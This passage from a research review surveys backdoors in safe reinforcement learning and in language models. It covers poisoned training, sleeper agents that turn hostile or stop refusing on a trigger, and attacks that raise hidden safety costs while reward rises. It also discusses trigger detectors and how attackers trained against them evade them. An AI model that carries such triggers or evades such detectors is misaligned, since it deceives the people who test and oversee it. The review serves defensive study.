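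No published experiment appears to implant a trigger and then compare how often mean, CVaR and almost-sure tests accept the policy. The closest design is in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which compares a limit on the average violation rate across all scenarios with a separate limit for each scenario. Both limits are 0.05, so the learners differ only in the kind of constraint. The paper notes that a policy can meet the average limit by violating often in a hard scenario and never in easy ones. The hard scenario then works much like a trigger, except that the planner knows the list of scenarios in advance, while an attacker's trigger is unknown to the buyer.

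### Rarer triggers and weaker backdoors

The backdoors weakened as triggered episodes became rarer in training. This table averages the nine combinations of task and algorithm for each n.

| n | Average cost without trigger | Average cost with trigger | Policies that met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 42.1 | 9 of 9 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 37.3 | 9 of 9 |
| 15 | 20.2 | 38.3 | 9 of 9 |
| 20 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 8 of 9 |
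| 25 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 5 of 9 |

In four of the five failures, triggered cost stayed below 25, and one of these also had a lower reward with the trigger. The fifth exceeded the budget without the trigger, with a cost of 25.6. Guo and colleagues extended the AntGoal tests to n = 100 and found that reward and cost tended to fall further in both conditions. They attribute this to cautious examples increasingly dominating the training data.

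Some of the successes are also doubtful. The PPO-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal with n = 20 counts as a success because its average cost was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it. With 100 episodes per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 4, so the difference could easily be noise. In 12 of the 40 successful cases, the difference is less than twice its standard error. The evidence is much stronger for TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO on CarGoal and PointGoal, where the difference exceeds three standard errors in all 20 combinations.

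This gives little protection against an attacker who controls training. The attacker can include the trigger in every fifth training episode, then deliver the policy to a buyer whose test episodes never contain the trigger. The finding matters more when the adversary is the optimised policy itself, because it has to learn any trigger from the episodes it encounters.

Defences for robots have mostly searched for triggers that lower returns. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), for example, searches over sequences of an opponent's actions and treats a sequence as a trigger if it leads to low returns. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, however, reward rose with the trigger in 44 of the 45 policies, so a search for low returns would steer away from the vase arrangement. A defender could search for high cost instead, but would have to include the positions of objects in the search.

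### Raising cost without a backdoor

An attacker who alters a policy's inputs can achieve a similar effect even if nobody has tampered with the policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, slightly altered what simulated robots observed without changing their surroundings. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving its track. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle larger than the permitted area.

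One attack feeds the robot the false observation that leads it to the most rewarding action. This raises cost because, if a policy already earns the highest reward available within the budget, any policy that earns more must exceed the budget. An attacker who can push the reward above that maximum is therefore certain to cause violations, while an operator who monitors only reward sees an improvement.

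The table shows the results of this attack on policies trained with a version of PPO-Lagrangian, averaged over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. The last column gives the cost under the same attack after adversarial training, in which a different attack, designed to maximise cost, distorts the robot's observations while it learns.

| Task | Cost, no attack | Cost, attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Cost under attack after adversarial training |
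|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 561 | 625 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 78.8 | 346 | 359 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 703 | 714 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 447 | 296 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 20.0 | 707 | 122 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 187 | 232 | 9.0 |

The Run policies had very low costs before the attack, so they test the stricter constraints better than the backdoored robots do. Drone-Run had no violations in its 250 ordinary episodes. For Car-Run, the reported average and standard deviation imply that no episode cost more than about 6. With a budget of 25, both samples would pass an expected-cost test and a CVaR test, and no episode in either breaks the almost-sure limit. Under attack, the average costs were 79 and 184. Replacing the average with a tail measure would not have helped, because the tests contained no altered observations.

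The attack was less successful on two of the Circle tasks. Reward fell by a third on Car-Circle and by more than four fifths on Drone-Circle, which an operator would probably notice. Cost also rose much less on Drone-Circle. An older attack, designed to make the robot's actions differ as much as possible from its usual ones, lowered reward but did little to raise cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing badly may stay away from the dangerous areas.

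Adversarial training kept the average cost under attack below 25 on all six tasks, whereas the Car-Run policy trained with random noise still had a cost of 184 under attack. Adversarial training reduced reward in ordinary episodes by 10% to 56%. This training works because the attacker may change each observation only slightly, so the developer can search the same small range of changes during training. A developer who doesn't know that five vases arranged in a cross are a trigger has no such range to search.

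### Language models that wait for a cue

In the best-known experiments with implanted triggers in language models, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" in 2024. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), one trigger was the current year stated in the model's instructions. In another version, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model write that it hated the user. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

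These experiments measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, rather than a cost. To relate this to an average-cost limit, suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0. If a share p of prompts contain the trigger, a model that responds harmfully to 1% of ordinary prompts and to every triggered prompt has an average cost of 0.01 + 0.99p. With a limit of 0.02, it passes as long as p is no more than about 1%.

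Hubinger and colleagues had full control of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could do by slipping documents into the training data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text plus 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

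The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. Success was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks ended with increases above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so even a test drawn at random from the model's own training data would rarely contain the trigger.

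Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a behaviour more dangerous than producing gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

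This seems to conflict with the robot results, in which backdoors weakened as the share of triggered episodes fell. But if Guo and colleagues kept the length of training fixed, a larger n also meant fewer triggered episodes in total, and we could not tell from their results whether the smaller share or the smaller number weakened the backdoors.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they created by poisoning survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. When they continued training one poisoned model on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues, who found backdoors more persistent in larger models, did not insert theirs during the initial training.

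### Finding a trigger nobody has seen

Later work gives defenders better options than testing responses to ordinary prompts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three regularities:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and certain prompts make them reproduce fragments, sometimes including the trigger.
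- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable.
- Incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by these signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

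The third regularity distinguishes these backdoors from the provably undetectable ones based on digital signatures. Models that learn a trigger from examples usually also respond to inputs slightly different from it, whereas an almost correct input has no effect on a signature-based backdoor. Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels gives a related reason for optimism, but it requires examples of the trigger, which the scanner is meant to supply.

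Haselhorst and colleagues also exploit generalisation, but they use a model's internal activations. They train a second model, presumed clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns only the ordinary behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and inspects the prompts on which their activations differ most.

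In one test, the trigger was an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter. Triggered prompts differed by about 204 standard deviations more than ordinary ones, and near misses by about 4. For a reconstruction of the sleeper agent, the figures were 15 and 6. The method was less decisive when the trigger required both a claim of working for the federal government and a request for a policy position, where the figures were 7 and 4. A near miss can therefore point to the trigger even though constraints on C cannot detect it, because the response is harmless and has zero cost. The method still depends on the defender's prompts coming close to the trigger.

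Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with the original model's and ranks tokens by how strongly the changes act on them, relative to a few clean fine-tuned versions. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

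Khilar then built attacks against this method, including one that added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed against it on both models at every penalty strength tested, while the backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against an attacker who knew their method and tried to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. They found that this attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. The two results concern different methods and attacks, but Khilar's shows that a method with a perfect score against attackers unaware of it can fail against one who trains to evade it.

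Simpler detectors, called linear probes, read a model's activations while it is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes on sleeper agents ranked a response that was about to turn harmful above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples did not reveal the trigger. Such a probe can act when the trigger arrives, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger was in testing.

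### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Finding a trigger does not by itself show how to disable it. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar result in models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could prevent it.

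Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tried to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender does not know. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight planted behaviours, including switching language, changing the tone of a text, writing in capitals and repeating a fixed sentence. Each trigger was three unusual words. They trained a model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others.

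In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, and so did removing the triggers for upper and lower case. The same amount of training on clean text did not suppress the French trigger. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's.

Backdoors that output a fixed sentence were the exception. Their triggers still worked almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed, and removing one fixed-sentence backdoor did not reliably remove the other. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, so each approach may work where the other is weak, though neither study tested them together.

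*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its internal activations instead of its prompts. In the models tested, this improved the removal of implanted triggers that the trainers did not know. The 2024 result is therefore still a reason not to rely on ordinary safety training, but it no longer suggests that implanted triggers are generally impossible to remove.
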